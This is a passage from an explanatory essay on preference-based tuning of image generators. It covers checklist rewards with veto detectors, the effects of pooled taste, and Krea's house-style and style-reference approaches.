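This is weaker evidence that users got what they asked for, because the developers chose realism as the target before training, and everyone who uses the tuned generator gets that style. Another style requires another training run, though that takes only about ten minutes on 32 processors.

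The method also depends on which words the reward model has learned. "Painting" was the most common of these style words in the HPS v2 training data and gave the best results. "Cyberpunk" was rarer, and training towards it left grid-like marks in the images and barely improved people's ratings. For a Renaissance look, the researchers had to add "oil painting" to the description. People who want a rare style are therefore still at a disadvantage, because few of the pooled ratings involved it.

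### Adding checklists to five million votes

Ban and colleagues kept the general preference score but added checks on the content of each image. The Arena votes behind that score cover images from more than 100 generators. The full reward has three other components:

- For requested content, a language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. A second model looks at the image and answers them, and the reward is the share answered "yes". If the image has no mandala, the question about whether the mandala is symmetrical automatically counts as "no".
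- For unwanted content, another list asks, for example, whether the background is plain. This list counts only for "strict" prompts, which leave little room for additions. A woman on the road would be a fair addition to "a country road in an Impressionist style", but an extra object would spoil a logo.
- Two detectors look for known forms of reward hacking, namely garbled text and a drift towards photorealism when the prompt names another style. To detect drift, the judging model compares the new image with one that the untuned generator made from the same prompt.

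Training first puts each score on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, then adds the scores with equal weights. The detectors instead act as a veto. If one finds a problem, any positive preference score becomes zero.

| | Preference | Requested content | Unwanted content | Sum | Sum after veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat cartoon | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
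| Photorealistic version | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −0.8 |

In this invented case, the checklists alone aren't enough, because the photorealistic image's appeal outweighs its failures. The veto removes that advantage. It adds no points for passing, so the generator can't earn reward merely by satisfying the detectors. When the researchers gave points for passing instead, the tuned generator's win rate against the untuned one fell from 63.5% to 52.6%.

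The next table shows what each component contributed. Two AI judges compared images from each tuned version with images from untuned FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. A result of 50% means no improvement.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, and unwanted content on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
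| Both, and unwanted content on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same with vetoes | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two generators | 66.0% | 57.2% |

A checklist alone did worse than pooled preference. It produced washed-out images that sometimes lacked the requested style, so a list of what a picture must contain evidently leaves out much of what makes it good. Combining the checklist with pooled preference gave the largest gain. The results of the later steps are less certain, because each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points and the researchers used Gemini's judgments to choose which stage of each training run to report. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, limiting the unwanted-content check to strict prompts had almost no benefit, though the benefit was large when PickScore supplied the preference reward.

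People then compared the results in blind votes on Arena. FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,133 points to 1,190 without the vetoes and to 1,202 with the averaged version, but the 12-point difference between the two could easily be chance. Ideogram 4, a stronger generator, gained only about 20 points, equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against its original version. The test included only composed rewards, so without a preference-only version to compare, the votes can't show how much the checklists contributed. Arena also supplied the reward's training data, and its pooled score can rise even if some users find that the model serves their requests less well.

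### What a checklist leaves to its author

A checklist still depends on someone's decisions about which questions to include and when they apply, even if it seems more neutral than a taste score. Language models wrote Ban and colleagues' questions, and no human annotators checked the ones about requested content. For every strict prompt, the checklist also included a question about whether the image was free of prominent details that the prompt hadn't requested. This makes sense for a logo, but when the researchers applied it to all prompts, one picture's harmless background became flat white. Deciding which prompts are strict is also error-prone. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts, and the automatic classifier missed 22 of the 122 they considered strict.

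Written criteria can also reintroduce pooled taste. *RLBFF* (2025) trains reward models on yes-or-no principles and tests them partly on human judgements of qualities such as "awkward phrasing". To avoid errors, the test includes only labels on which all three annotators agreed. Like the agreement filter on HPSv3's training pairs, this rule excludes most minority judgements. A reward model can then score well by applying the majority's idea of awkwardness, even though the criterion sounds objective.

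Users may also not know what to write. Ban and colleagues removed very short prompts from their training data, which probably helped the checklists but left out people who had said little about what they wanted. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) argues that users can counter the glossy "AI look" with elaborate prompts or their own fine-tuning, but that only a small group of enthusiasts and professionals will make the effort, so everyone else depends on the default.

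### A house style instead of an average

Krea, a company that makes image tools, responded by deliberately choosing a default. It developed FLUX.1 Krea with Black Forest Labs, the maker of FLUX, and released it in 2025. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* quotes Krea's example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. A developer could serve each of them well with their own ratings, but merging the ratings gives a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy". According to *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's account, the company blamed such mixtures for simple symmetrical compositions and softened textures. It recommended a bias towards a clear artistic direction, and found that fewer than a million very good images were enough for this stage of training. *Free AI Image Generator That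 Actually Makes Images Look Human* adds that Krea collected preferences from raters who understood the project's aesthetic aims, instead of using broad public datasets.

Krea's argument describes the compromise outcome, which is only one possible result of pooling. When one group is clearly larger, as in the earlier 60/40 example, most people can get their favourite. Krea's two users would also often type different prompts, one asking for a fashion photograph and the other for a line drawing, so a reward that used those words properly could serve both. The argument is strongest for prompts such as "a woman in a red coat", where the two users expect different looks but don't specify them.

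Raters who share an aim will disagree less, which gives a clearer training signal. But their agreement comes from how the company chose them, so it isn't evidence of how many users share their taste. A single house style can be worse on average than a compromise, as the grainy picture was in the 60/40 example. If one company offered a grainy house style and another a glossy one, everyone could choose their favourite. House styles therefore help most when there are several and users know which one suits them.

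There is little evidence on how much people like FLUX.1 Krea. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* says that it beat earlier open models in human preference tests and matched the company's closed FLUX1.1 [pro], but gives no figures. The announcement also promises "diverse" images, which is odd because the developers had trained the model towards a particular look. Outside tests are mixed. Guo and colleagues found that FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for unattractive images more often than Flux Dev did, but the two have different base models, so the raters' preferences may not explain the difference. Shen, Li and colleagues, most of them at Tencent, report that their SRPO-tuned version of FLUX.1-dev outperformed FLUX.1 Krea. They used HPSv2.1, a pooled reward, so a model can escape the AI look without raters who share a taste.

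### Letting users show the style they want

Krea took a different approach with its next generator, Krea 2. In the launch post, Krea (2026) complained that other image models tend to produce something "polished, safe, and nice", and said it wanted to give users more control over how an image looks. Krea is describing its competitors here, but the technical report gives enough detail to show what it changed.

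The first change was in the training data. Lee, Millon and colleagues argue in *Krea 2 Technical Report* that filtering by aesthetic score introduces hidden biases, because a filter may reject motion blur that the photographer intended. In the main stage of training, they used quality scores only to drop extremely poor images, not to show the generator high-scoring images more often. This filter was much lighter than the one Stable Diffusion's developers applied with the LAION predictor. Lee, Millon and colleagues also kept some unattractive images on the grounds that accurate captions make them useful. A generator that has learned what "blurry" looks like can produce blur on request or avoid it.

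The second change was a style-reference system, in which a user supplies one or more pictures, sets how strongly each should affect the result, and describes the subject in words. This suits someone who recognizes the look they want but can't name it. It also lets the same person use a grainy film still for a horror poster and a bright brochure for a hotel, without rating hundreds of images or keeping two profiles. The main difficulty is separating style from content, since objects from the reference picture can appear in the new one.

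Krea trained a language model to expand users' short prompts into detailed descriptions. When the developers rewarded it for the quality of the resulting images, it tended to settle on a single safe style. They added a reward for visual variety among the images made from each prompt, but the variety disappeared again when they reduced that reward's weight too far. Even when the prompt specifies a style, an image-quality reward can therefore push images towards sameness if it also trains the model that writes the prompt.

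Krea 2 also relies on general taste. After the main training stage, the developers tuned it on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images, then on choices by in-house annotators who knew the model's quirks. The final stage combines rewards for following the prompt, rendering text and avoiding structural errors with a general aesthetic reward, which the developers describe as the main driver of that stage. This aesthetic reward is a Bradley–Terry model, and the developers don't say whose choices it was trained on. Krea 2 may have learned a wide range of styles early on, but a single aesthetic score for all users still shaped its default look.

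Independent evidence about the controls is limited. According to Krea's *Release Notes* (2026), another company, Contra Labs, ranked the large version of Krea 2 second for style fidelity, 0.14 points behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2. If so, a general-purpose competitor copied styles at least as well, so Krea's approach to data may not be necessary for copying styles. A style-fidelity test also gives every generator a reference picture, so it can't show what results the many users who never supply one would get.

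*Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Krea released Krea 3, an image-editing model that customers can train on a particular product, person or style. Krea says the model changes only what the user asks. The user's picture gives the model more information than a text prompt does, because it already contains most of the look the user wants to keep.
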